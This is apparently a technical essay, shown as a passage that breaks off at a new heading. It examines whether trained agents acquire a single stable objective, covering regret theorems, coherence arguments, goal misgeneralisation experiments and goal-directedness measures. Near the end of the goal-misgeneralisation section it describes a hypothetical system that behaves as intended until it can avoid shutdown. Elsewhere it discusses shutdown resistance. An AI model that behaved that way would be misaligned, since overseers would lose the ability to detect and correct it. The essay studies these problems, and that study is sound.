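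Training could easily produce strengths like these. Suppose a rule's strength increases by one for every six points it earns. If the robot has met litter 15 times and an open window twice, the litter rule has earned 30 points and the window rule 12, which gives strengths of 5 and 2. These strengths combine the value of each action with how often the opportunity arose, but to choose well at closing time, the robot needs the value alone.

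The robot could also make one correct choice with the wrong scale. With strengths of 5 for the litter and 6 for the window, it would shut the window. But suppose the window is stiff and closes only with probability p, while picking up the litter always works. If the robot compares 5 with 6p, it will prefer the litter until p reaches 0.83. By the scorer's values, it should switch at p = 0.33, where both options are worth two points. Between these probabilities, the robot wrongly chooses the litter and loses up to three points on average. Establishing the scale would require testing the robot on a range of trade-offs with different odds.

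### Which theorems test trade-offs

An agent can pass tests that present each context separately without having a common scale of value across them, however many contexts the tests include. The theorems differ in whether they use only tests of this kind.

| Source of the tests | What the agent compares in one choice | Trade-off in value across contexts? |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt, context visible | Actions in that context | No |
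| Richens and Everitt, context hidden | Actions across a mixture of contexts | Yes |
| Richens and colleagues | The chances of two ways to meet a goal | No |
| Nayebi | The chance of an observation against its opposite or a lottery | No |
| Harwood and colleagues | The total reward from different plans | Yes |

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the trade-offs come from random mixtures of interventions. Suppose the robot must choose between checking the floor and checking the window, but the observer has blocked its view of both. The robot knows only that the window is open with probability p, and that otherwise there is litter on the floor. Checking the window gains 6p points on average and checking the floor gains 2(1 − p), so the robot should switch at p = 0.25. If it instead gave the window a weight of 2 and the floor a weight of 5, it would switch at p = 0.71 and could lose up to 3.7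 points on average. To keep regret low under every mixture, the robot must therefore make choices that reflect the true ratio of three to one.

This lets an observer recover the common scale from the robot's choices. The robot may not encode that scale, though, since a rule to check the window when p is above 0.25 would work just as well. If the robot can always see which context it is in, an observer can't recover such a scale from its choices.

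In the either-or goals of Richens and colleagues, every way of meeting a goal counts equally, so the goals don't express trade-offs in value. Suppose a robot is told to pick up the litter or shut the window, and it would succeed at the first with probability 0.9 and at the second with 0.6. The competent choice is to pick up the litter. If the two successes were worth two points and six, shutting the window would be the better choice, by 3.6 expected points to 1.8. An agent can therefore be optimal on the whole family of goals without ranking any goal above another.

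Nayebi scores each bet separately and averages the results. The average puts all the bets on one scale for the evaluator, but the agent never has to lose one bet to win another. Harwood and colleagues do test trade-offs, because an agent that maximises its total reward must sometimes pass up a small reward to reach a larger one. But they assume the agent maximises a single reward, so their result can't show that competence requires one.

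### Modular tasks and changing regimes

Two of Nayebi's corollaries appear to support a contextual organisation more directly. Both extend his memory theorem about histories that look alike but require opposite bets.

Corollary 3 applies when the tests fall into separate blocks, such as tests about doors and tests about batteries. Let pᵢ be the share of tests in block i, and δ̄ the agent's average regret over the paired histories. Draw a pair of histories and a test from block i at random, and let qᵢ be the probability that the agent's memory merges the histories even though the test calls for opposite bets. If we count only bets with odds of at least 80 to 20,

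qᵢ ≤ 2δ̄ / (0.75pᵢ).

Overall regret is the average of the blocks' regrets, weighted by their shares, so a block with share pᵢ can have an average regret of at most δ̄/pᵢ. Applying the memory theorem to that block proves the result. With an overall average regret of 0.03, the limit is 16% for a block that contains half the tests and 80% for one that contains a tenth. For a block with a twentieth of the tests, the formula gives more than 100%, so the agent could confuse every relevant pair of histories.

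Nayebi calls this *informational modularity* and expects capable systems to develop specialised modules, but the corollary requires only that the agent's memory contain the information each block needs. An agent that kept its whole history in one undivided record would never merge two different histories, so it would satisfy the corollary without any modules.

Corollary 4 concerns hidden *regimes*, which are background conditions that the agent cannot see directly. Suppose the office corridor is clear on 80% of evenings in term time but only 20% in the holidays, when decorators block it. The robot sees the same empty lobby either way and has to bet on whether it can get through. As with the two identical corridors, low regret requires it to remember something that tells the two cases apart, and the limit on confusing them is the same, 2δ̄/0.75.

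A robot could use this memory to activate contextual values. It might have one set of priorities for term time and another for the holidays, and switch between them when the regime changes. But a robot with a single lasting objective would need the same memory to predict whether the corridor was clear, so the corollary isn't evidence for either design over the other.

Nayebi's Corollary 5 sharpens the difficulty. It considers two agents whose regret on the same tests approaches zero and whose memories make no unnecessary distinctions. If the tests expose every relevant difference between histories, each agent's memory can be computed from the other's. One agent could have a single objective and the other a different set of values for each regime, and an investigator who examined only what they remembered about their histories could not tell them apart.

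A lasting goal would not count as memory in this framework, because Nayebi defines memory as a function of the agent's history, and a goal that never changes is the same after every history. His regimes also matter only if they change what the agent can expect to observe. If a clear corridor were twice as valuable during the holidays but just as likely, no bet would reverse, and Corollary 4 would not require the robot to notice the holidays.

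### Objections to shard theory

The robot with two rules shows that contextual competence is possible, at least on tests without trade-offs. Shard theory goes further and predicts that reinforcement tends to produce agents with several contextual values. In an interview with AXRP (2023), an AI safety research podcast, Pope contrasts these agents with ones that coherently optimise a utility function.

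Some critics consider shard theory too vague to make predictions. On a loose reading of the definition, even an agent with a single objective has a shard, which every context activates. It is also unclear how many neurons make up a shard, or whether a neuron can move from one shard to another during training. Other critics say the correct parts of the theory already existed in neuroscience and in models of the mind as a collection of agents.

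Proponents predict, more specifically, that an agent will have multiple goals, that its history of reinforcement will show which contexts activate each one, and that researchers can alter the circuits behind one goal without altering those behind the others. An agent with one goal in every context would contradict the first prediction, and researchers have begun to test the other two on a network trained to solve mazes. But the theory still has no equation for how bids combine, so we cannot use it to predict whether our robot would pick up the litter or shut the window.

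A more serious objection is that contextual values might not last, because an agent that reflects on its conflicting values could decide to reorganise them. For example, a person who could edit her own mind might keep a few large ambitions and remove her taste for good food and her desire for revenge. ErisApprentice (2024) makes a related objection in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*: the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make the learning of values less local. A decision in one context could then change what a person values in many others.

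One reply is that the agent's existing values would determine the outcome of its reflection. A taste for good food would count against a plan to remove that taste, provided that thinking about the plan activated it. The agent might then compromise and keep all its values, but the compromise could produce a single objective. If our robot reflected on its two rules and permanently set their strengths to 2 and 6, it would have a common scale for litter and windows without giving up either value. Reflection could therefore make an agent more coherent, but how much depends on whether the agent can change its values and whether its current values favour doing so. Low regret in separate contexts doesn't guarantee either condition. Whether inconsistent agents lose out to people who exploit them is a separate argument.

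Contextual values may also fail in unfamiliar situations. If a pipe bursts, neither of the robot's rules applies, so it might carry on looking for litter while the office floods. Brooks addressed this problem by keeping the lower layers running, so that a robot would still avoid collisions when its higher layers produced no useful action. This prevents some accidents, but it would not protect the office from water damage.

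A shared world model is a better answer, because a value can then respond to what the model predicts as well as to what the robot sees. If the robot shuts windows because it expects rain to damage the room, the same value might also respond to a burst pipe. But this depends on which value training reinforced, since one that responds to open windows and one that responds to expected water damage could produce the same behaviour until a pipe bursts.

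If the tests include burst pipes, a robot that ignores them has high regret and doesn't count as robust. Its designers could fix this by adding a third value that responds only to pipes. The robot would then have zero regret in all three contexts but would still have no reliable way to choose between the pipe and the litter.

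## Whether trade-offs force a single objective

According to the *coherence argument*, a robot like this, which has no common scale, will sooner or later make choices that are bad even by its own standards, and this gives it a reason to adopt such a scale. The argument doesn't require anyone to score the robot from outside.

### Paying to go in circles

Suppose the office has three charging docks. The robot prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time strongly enough to spend one unit of battery on the move. It starts at A, moves to C, then to B, and then back to A, with three fewer units than it had at the start. Such an agent is called a *money pump*, because anyone who could collect the unit it spends on each move would gain three units per lap. The robot loses those units even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

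This version works only on an agent that considers each offer without looking ahead. Suppose the robot knows it will get exactly three offers, to leave A for C, C for B, and B for A. It can predict that if it reached B, it would go on to A. So at C, its choice is between staying and giving up two more units to end up at A. It prefers C to A, so it stays, having given up one unit for a dock it likes better than the first. More elaborate pumps can catch some agents that look ahead.

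### The expected-utility theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences among lotteries maximise expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
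- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y when the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds for other probabilities.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The robot's preferences among docks violate transitivity. The theorem itself does not involve losses, so the money pump is a separate argument for transitivity as a premise. A robot that can't rank a burst pipe against litter violates completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two outcomes. Completeness matters most here because it assumes much of what the argument was supposed to establish.

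Without completeness, avoiding sure losses yields something weaker. Suppose the robot has a fixed price for every move, meaning the most battery it would spend, or a negative number if it would have to gain charge. Nobody can pump it if the prices around every loop add up to zero or less. By a standard result about networks, this is true exactly when we can give each dock a value V such that

price(X → Y) ≤ V(Y) − V(X).

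In other words, the robot never pays more than the gain in value. But many sets of values may fit. If the robot would pay up to two units to move from A to B and would demand at least five to move back, then V(B) − V(A) can be anything from two to five. The prices determine the difference only if the most the robot would pay to move to B equals the least it would demand to move back, which amounts to assuming completeness.

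### Any behaviour maximises something

Whether the circling robot loses anything it values depends on what its preferences are about. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how to construct a utility function for any policy. Like one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate rewards, the function awards a point for whatever the policy does. The circling robot gets the maximum score on its function, and a robot that constantly twitches gets the maximum on its own. Shah concludes that we can't infer that an agent has goals merely from its intelligence. He treats whether people will build agents with goals as a separate question.

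Circling can still be harmful, but the coherence argument needs the further premise that the agent cares about outcomes, such as its final position and remaining charge, and not about the steps themselves. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) makes this premise explicit by rewarding only the final state.

For example, suppose the robot can reach either dock A or dock B by closing time from both the lobby and the corridor, and it goes to A from the lobby but to B from the corridor. If only the final dock matters and the robot isn't indifferent between them, one of these choices must be a mistake. But both can be optimal if its moves along the way also have value. *Coherence of caches and agents* similarly shows that any set of values an agent might assign to states fits some short-term utility function, so those values are meaningfully constrained only when long-term utility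 alone counts.

Wentworth's proof also breaks down when the agent is uncertain about the current state, as a robot in a real building usually is.

### A committee without a common scale

Even an agent that cares only about outcomes need not have a single utility function. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth describes a committee that shares a pizza and changes it only if no member objects. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. They would swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both, but never one topping for the other. No swap they accept leaves either member worse off, so no series of swaps can bring them back to their original pizza with less than they had.

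The committee is not indifferent between the two toppings. If somebody adds extra pepperoni to the pepperoni pizza, the first member likes it more, but the second still won't give up mushrooms for it. A utility function that treated both refusals as indifference would have to value the mushroom pizza the same as each pepperoni pizza, even though the committee prefers one pepperoni pizza to the other.

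Wentworth shows that for any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options, some committee of this kind represents them. The committee may be only attributed to the agent, as a way of describing its preferences. An agent might fail to rank two options because it lacks information or time to think, without containing two parts that disagree.

Committees can also represent preferences that depend on the past. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, which offers few easy profits but generally has no utility function. Its trades depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on earlier trades. He argues that selection tends to eliminate systems that waste resources, but that there is usually no selection pressure against this kind of path-dependence.

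### A pump for incomplete preferences

Coherence arguments rely on the claim that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's do not concern dominated strategies. *Dutch book* theorems, which are about agents that accept bets guaranteed to lose them money, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

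In Thornley's example of a gap in preferences, a person can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it to the album, but it doesn't. Suppose she has the egg and the dollar. Somebody offers to swap them for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she accepts both, she has lost a dollar.

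If she tossed a coin whenever she had no preference, she would lose the dollar a quarter of the time. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that an agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she can't accept the egg alone, so she keeps the album. The rule blocks every pump of this kind. Thornley also proves that it never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it takes its own later choices into account.

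The rule requires memory and makes an agent's preferences harder to infer. If two copies of an agent face these offers, one might keep the egg and the dollar while the other takes the album. An observer who assumed strict preferences would infer opposite rankings, although the copies have the same preferences and neither has made a mistake.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but Thornley points out that those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. In the comments, Shah objected that at least one coherence theorem exists, and proved that an agent with fixed prices must avoid cycles if nobody can pump it. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that an agent without cycles need not maximise expected utility, and neither claimed to have derived completeness. By the end, Shah accepted that there are no coherence theorems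 in Thornley's sense, and they disagreed mainly about whether people had been making a major error.

### Why a committee might merge

An agent can avoid every money pump and still miss opportunities. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker defends Wentworth's view that there is no reason to expect competition to eliminate path-dependence. The other disagrees because path-dependent agents pass up free gains.

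*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) develops this reply into an argument against Wentworth's earlier position. In its example, David and John share a pizza, and each can veto any change. They value three of the toppings as follows.

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

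Suppose on half their evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both use their vetoes, David averages 2 points and John 1.5. If they agree beforehand to give up their vetoes, David averages 2.5 and John 2.

If the second offer comes three times as often as the first, this agreement would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery, in which John gives up his veto completely and David gives up his with probability one third. They then eat anchovy as often as before, but have pepperoni instead of mushroom on a quarter of evenings, so each gains 0.25 points on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that committees have an incentive to keep making such agreements until they behave like a single utility maximiser.

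They present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and identify several weaknesses. David and John look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. The two men also need similar expectations about future offers. The agreement has to be binding, because John will want his veto back as soon as somebody offers anchovy.

A further problem is that the committee can get these gains without completing its preferences, just by comparing whole plans in advance. In the first example, both members do worse if they use every veto than if they accept every offer, so they can reject the plan of using every veto without deciding whether anchovy is better than mushroom.

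The resulting behaviour would still look like the pursuit of a single objective. If the members can also choose lotteries between plans, any plan that they can't improve for one member without harming the other maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. In the first example, accepting every offer is best whenever David's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds. An observer could therefore attribute a utility function to the committee, but couldn't infer the exact weights from its choices, and the committee might adopt different weights if it expected different offers.

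The argument also does not favour the weights a designer would want. If the office robot merged its two values with weights of 5 for litter and 2 for the window, it would be just as coherent as with the correct weights of 2 and 6.

This dispute has practical consequences for AI safety. Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences about when people shut them down, so that they have no reason to resist. Wentworth and Lorell point out that this might not work if such a system has an incentive to complete its preferences.

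### The agent's standard and the scorer's

The world-model theorems judge an agent differently.

| | World-model theorems | Coherence arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of success | A known score or goal from outside | The agent's own preferences |
| Main premise | Low regret across many shifts or goals | No dominated strategies, given a fixed set of outcomes |
| Conclusion | An approximate model of the real environment | No cycles, or a utility function if completeness and the other axioms hold |

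An agent can meet either standard without meeting the other. A robot that consistently wants every window open is immune to money pumps, but it scores badly in an office that needs them shut. A robot with circular preferences among docks has no regret if its score doesn't depend on which dock it uses or how much battery it uses.

If the score covers these choices, low regret limits circling. Suppose the scorer gives each dock a value and subtracts one point per unit of battery. Over a full lap, the changes in dock value cancel out and the robot loses three points, so at least one of the three moves must score a point or more below staying put. An agent with a regret of less than one point on every such choice can't complete the lap. In general, a loop of n moves that loses L points requires a regret of at least L/n on one of them. Low regret on the lotteries that recover an agent's values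 also ties those values to the scorer's.

Coherence arguments provide no such link to a particular goal. A commenter on *Selection Theorems* adds that the standard coherence theorems assume that preferences do not change over time. These theorems therefore can't be used to prove that an objective is stable.

### What training would have to do

Reinforcement learning resembles the outside standard, since it adjusts a system to earn a reward that the developers chose. If the reward penalizes battery use, circling lowers the reward. If the reward depends only on the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests, training discourages any detour that makes success less likely. But a reward for individual steps, such as each dock the robot visits, can encourage circling.

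Even an inconsistency that loses a lot of reward may survive training if it rarely comes up. If the three-unit loop occurs once in 10,000 training episodes, eliminating it raises the average reward by only 0.0003 units, which random variation could easily hide.

Training a system to imitate people provides even less pressure towards consistency. Suppose a third of them rank the docks A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A network without information about who is answering will be right most often if it gives the majority answer to each question, and those answers are circular. Developers could instead use the same comparisons to fit a single score for each dock, as some methods of training on human preferences do. All three docks would get the same score, which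 removes the cycle, but only because the method assumes a common scale.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence can still shape agents in three ways: agents may reform themselves, the processes that create them may favour coherence, and coherence may give them a competitive advantage. Self-reform comes closest to holding an agent to its own standard, but the agent must be able to recognise a conflict among its preferences and either change them or commit to a plan. Competition penalises only inconsistencies that lead to losses in practice.

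To show that training removes inconsistency, one would have to show that the inconsistency lowers reward during training by enough to affect what the system learns. One would also have to rule out local repairs. If the robot learned never to return to a dock it had left, it would stop at B instead of completing the lap, but its preferences would still be circular. Thornley's rule does something similar for incomplete preferences.

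If training produced a common scale, that scale would have to extend to trade-offs that never came up in training, such as dealing with a burst pipe versus picking up litter. Consistency tests on language models can reveal cyclic preferences, but a system that shows none might have either a common scale or a collection of separate fixes for particular inconsistencies.

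## Choosing shifts that separate the intended goal from a proxy

An agent that ranks outcomes consistently may still have the wrong goal. Suppose a game rewards an agent only for collecting a coin, and the coin is always at the far end of the level. An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that heads for the end must jump the same pits and dodge the same monsters, and they earn the same reward. Training improves these skills in every level, because an agent that falls into a pit loses the reward whichever goal it has. But training can favour one goal over the other only in levels where the two goals require different actions, and this game has no such levels.

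Reaching the end is a *proxy goal*, which agrees with the intended goal in training but can differ from it elsewhere. If somebody moves the coin and the agent skilfully runs past it to the end, the result is *goal misgeneralisation*. The reward was correct throughout training, so checking it for errors would not have revealed the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the moved coin as its example and describes the agent as having drawn the wrong general lesson from its training data. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise it may just lack the skill. Their definition requires only that the goal can be attributed to the agent, so the agent need not encode it.

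A skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and scored far worse than a random policy, although it could observe the penalties. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better world model could make things worse if the agent plans with a biased reward model.

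### The moved coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first explicit demonstration in trained agents. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and the coin is at the far right. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and reached the end, but it generally ignored the coin.

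The agent did collect some coins, but probably because they happened to be in its way rather than because it partly valued them. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in a replication, the agent earned almost the same reward as before.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of training levels. They counted runs in which the agent reached the end without the coin separately from runs in which it died or got stuck. Agents reached the end without the coin less often as the share of altered levels rose, and even 2% made a large difference. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position less, but in every level. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

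### Average and worst-case regret

A small share of altered levels may not always be enough, because a wrong goal adds little to average regret if it rarely matters. Suppose an agent that pursues a proxy loses one point whenever the proxy diverges from the intended goal, and shifts that separate the two make up 5% of the test distribution. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly has an average regret of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. An agent that pursues the intended goal but loses 0.05 points in every situation through small mistakes has the same average regret.

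| | Average regret | Highest regret under any shift |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal, slightly clumsy | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Proxy goal, no mistakes | 0.05 | 1 |

Both agents have an average regret of at most 0.1, but the one with the wrong goal exceeds 0.1 under at least one shift. Bounding regret under every shift therefore rules out that agent, while bounding the average does not. Nayebi's average-regret theorems have a similar weakness, since they allow an agent to have learned nothing about a small share of transitions.

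*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves both halves of this comparison for reinforcement learning. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let α be the share of training levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal. Suppose training finds a policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, that policy could be one that pursues the proxy after deployment. The theorem does not establish how likely this is.

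Their second theorem concerns training that minimises maximum regret across all levels. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible falls at most ε short of the optimum under the intended goal, whatever mixture of levels it meets after deployment. The theorem assumes the agent can see which level it is in, much as Richens and Everitt assume the agent knows which shift has occurred.

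To approximate such training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an *adversary*, a program that looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on those more often. They compared it with ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels. In one task, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the cheese had to be somewhere else in about 10% of levels for the mouse to learn to seek the cheese rather than the corner. With an adversary, 1% was enough. In a similar maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training also succeeded with 1%, so the share of exceptions needed depends heavily on the task.

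The adversary's success depended on how well it could measure regret. The best version calculated the highest possible score for each level exactly, and it worked in every task even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals. Other versions estimated this score from the agent's best result so far. In a task with keys and chests, high scores on the separating levels were hard to achieve by chance, so the estimate was too low to reveal the agent's regret. One adversary that relied on this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

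Richens and Everitt's theorem uses a worst-case bound. Moving the coin is a local intervention, so an agent with low regret under every such intervention would have to collect the coin wherever it was. More generally, the premise excludes pursuit of any proxy if, under at least one local intervention, acting on that proxy costs more than the regret bound allows. The CoinRun agent does not meet the premise, so its behaviour is not a counterexample to the theorem. (The game also breaks the assumption that the agent's decision leaves the environment unchanged.)

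The theorem is still not a result about goals, because it assumes the good behaviour a developer would want to establish. In training, the bound can apply only to the shifts the developers use. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies under every training shift. They prove that, in such an environment, a training method that may produce any agent optimal under those shifts may produce one that pursues the wrong utility function elsewhere. A worst-case bound over the training shifts can't prevent this if none of them separates the two utility functions.

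### Finding a separating shift

To check for a particular proxy, an evaluator needs a situation in which pursuing the proxy leads to different behaviour from pursuing the intended goal. The evaluator first lists goals that would explain the agent's behaviour in training. For CoinRun, these might be reaching the coin, reaching the wall at the end of the level, and moving right. The evaluator then looks for interventions under which the best actions for these goals differ.

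| | Coin | End wall | Moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, solid wall | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
| Coin halfway, solid wall | Stops at the coin | Passes the coin and stops at the wall | Passes the coin and stops at the wall |
| Coin halfway, wall that lets the agent through | Stops at the coin | Passes the coin and stops at the wall | Passes the coin and goes through the wall |

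Moving the coin separates the intended goal from both proxies but doesn't show which proxy the agent has learned. Koch and colleagues therefore also tested the agent with a wall it could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

The same network also estimated how much reward to expect from each state, but the agent did not use these estimates directly to choose its actions. The estimates were highest at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall.

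Research on what agents tend to learn can help identify candidate proxies. Koch and colleagues suggest looking for proxies that are simpler than the intended goal, easier to detect, or achieved more often. In their version of the keys-and-chests game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

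Brown and Young (2026) searched more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, and then trained some of the agents on a second object. To find out what the agents had learned to pursue, Brown and Young tested them on every pair from a set of 24 objects, which gave 276 kinds of maze. For an agent trained on the red cross, a maze with a red ring and a black cross separates colour from shape.

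Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour did. Koch and colleagues had found the opposite in a single comparison, where an agent trained to reach a yellow gem preferred a yellow star to a red gem. An evaluator should therefore consider both shape and colour as candidate goals. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked, so earlier training goals are candidates too, and the order of the stages can matter.

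These agents were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young scored every object and predicted that the agent would more often choose the one with the higher score. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. Nothing in training required this consistency, so it is some evidence that simple agents can acquire a common ranking without having to make trade-offs. But the agents chose only between objects in small mazes, and the ranking may not extend to other kinds of outcome.

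### How much weight to give it

Once the evaluator has found a separating shift, it needs enough weight in the test to reveal the wrong goal. If it makes up a share w of the test and the proxy costs c points there, the proxy adds wc to average regret. To push the average above a bound of δ, the evaluator needs

w > δ/c.

If the bound on average regret is 0.1 and pursuing the proxy loses one point under the shift, the shift must make up more than 10% of the test to exclude that proxy. If every proxy needs its own shift, a single test can exclude at most nine proxies, because ten shifts of more than 10% each would exceed the whole test. Reporting the regret for each shift separately is better, because good results on other shifts then can't offset a failure.

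Choosing the shifts deliberately also requires fewer tests. If situations that separate the goal from the proxy make up 5% of a distribution, an evaluator who samples at random needs 59 tests for a 95% chance of meeting at least one. If they make up 0.1%, the evaluator needs 2,995.

An agent could still fail under a separating shift because it lacks skill. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map, which gives little evidence about its goal. The evaluator should therefore check that the agent acts competently under the shift, as Koch and colleagues did by counting deaths separately, and that it could achieve the intended goal there. Training a second agent directly on the altered levels shows what score is achievable.

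Developers can also add the separating shift to training if they can score the agent's behaviour there. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method for cases where they can't. After ordinary training, an agent kept learning on levels with moved coins but received no information about rewards there, and the paper reports that it learned the correct goal. Unrewarded levels can show that the coin and the end of the level are different things, but not which of the two the developers intended, so such a method needs a further assumption to choose between them.

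### Candidates that nobody lists

Nobody can list every possible proxy. However many shifts an agent has passed, some other goal agrees with the intended one under all of them but differs under a shift nobody tried. For example, "collect the coin unless it is green" leads to the same behavior as "collect the coin" in every test where the coin is yellow.

An adversary avoids part of this problem because it can search for levels with high regret without identifying the proxy that causes it. It needs only the intended score and a way to generate levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained an agent on levels that never separated the goals, the adversary could still prevent the failure if it could edit those levels into ones that did. But an adversary that can only move walls and cheese cannot test how the mouse responds to a cat. The developers must also know what score the agent should get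 in the unusual situations the adversary finds, where their own instructions are often least clear.

Some separating conditions are easy to overlook because they never vary in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was sensible. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. The relevant shift was more time, which let the agent change its own surroundings by destroying the monsters.

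Outside a game, far more conditions stay fixed. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. It might have learned to book restaurants rather than arrange whatever she preferred, and few developers in 2019 would have thought to test how it behaved in a pandemic.

The procedure also assumes that the agent pursues its goal during the test. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that knows its developers would shut it down for bad behaviour, and therefore behaves exactly as intended until it can avoid being shut down. A shift separates the two goals in such a system only if it does not expect its developers to see the result.

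## Testing a trained system for a stable objective

An evaluator can test for a particular proxy only after thinking of it. Other tests look for signs that a system pursues any objective at all, or that its choices fit a single ranking. These tests differ in the access they require, from observing the system's behaviour or its answers to questions, to reading and changing the network's activations.

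### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a policy by how much easier it becomes to predict once we assume that it pursues a certain utility function. For each level of performance an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. They then find which of these policies best predicts the agent's actions, and compare it with uniform guessing. For a single choice among n actions,

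score = E[log π_best(action)] − log(1/n).

In one example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, for an average log probability of −0.50. Uniform guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

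If the evaluator does not know the utility function, the method searches for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a grid of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because doing well on an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score for the best utility function the search found stayed between 32 and 36. The best-fitting goal can be narrower than the real one. In this test, the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the true reward did.

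The score also depends on which outcomes the evaluator considers. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a goal about its own actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 too, because the measure treats minimising a utility function like maximising it. The score can't distinguish ends from means either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the agent scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week.

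The score's main limitation as a test of stability is that it covers only the situations in which the agent was observed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal might keep predicting behaviour after a shift while a spurious one would not, but they leave this to future work. A simple version of this test would compare the agent's scores in separate conditions with its score over all of them pooled. Suppose a mouse always approaches cheese by day and always avoids it at night. It scores 0.69 in each period, but its pooled score is 0, because no utility function that depends only on getting the cheese predicts its moves over both periods better than chance. The gap would measure how much the mouse's apparent goal changes with the time of day.

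### How much of its ability a system uses

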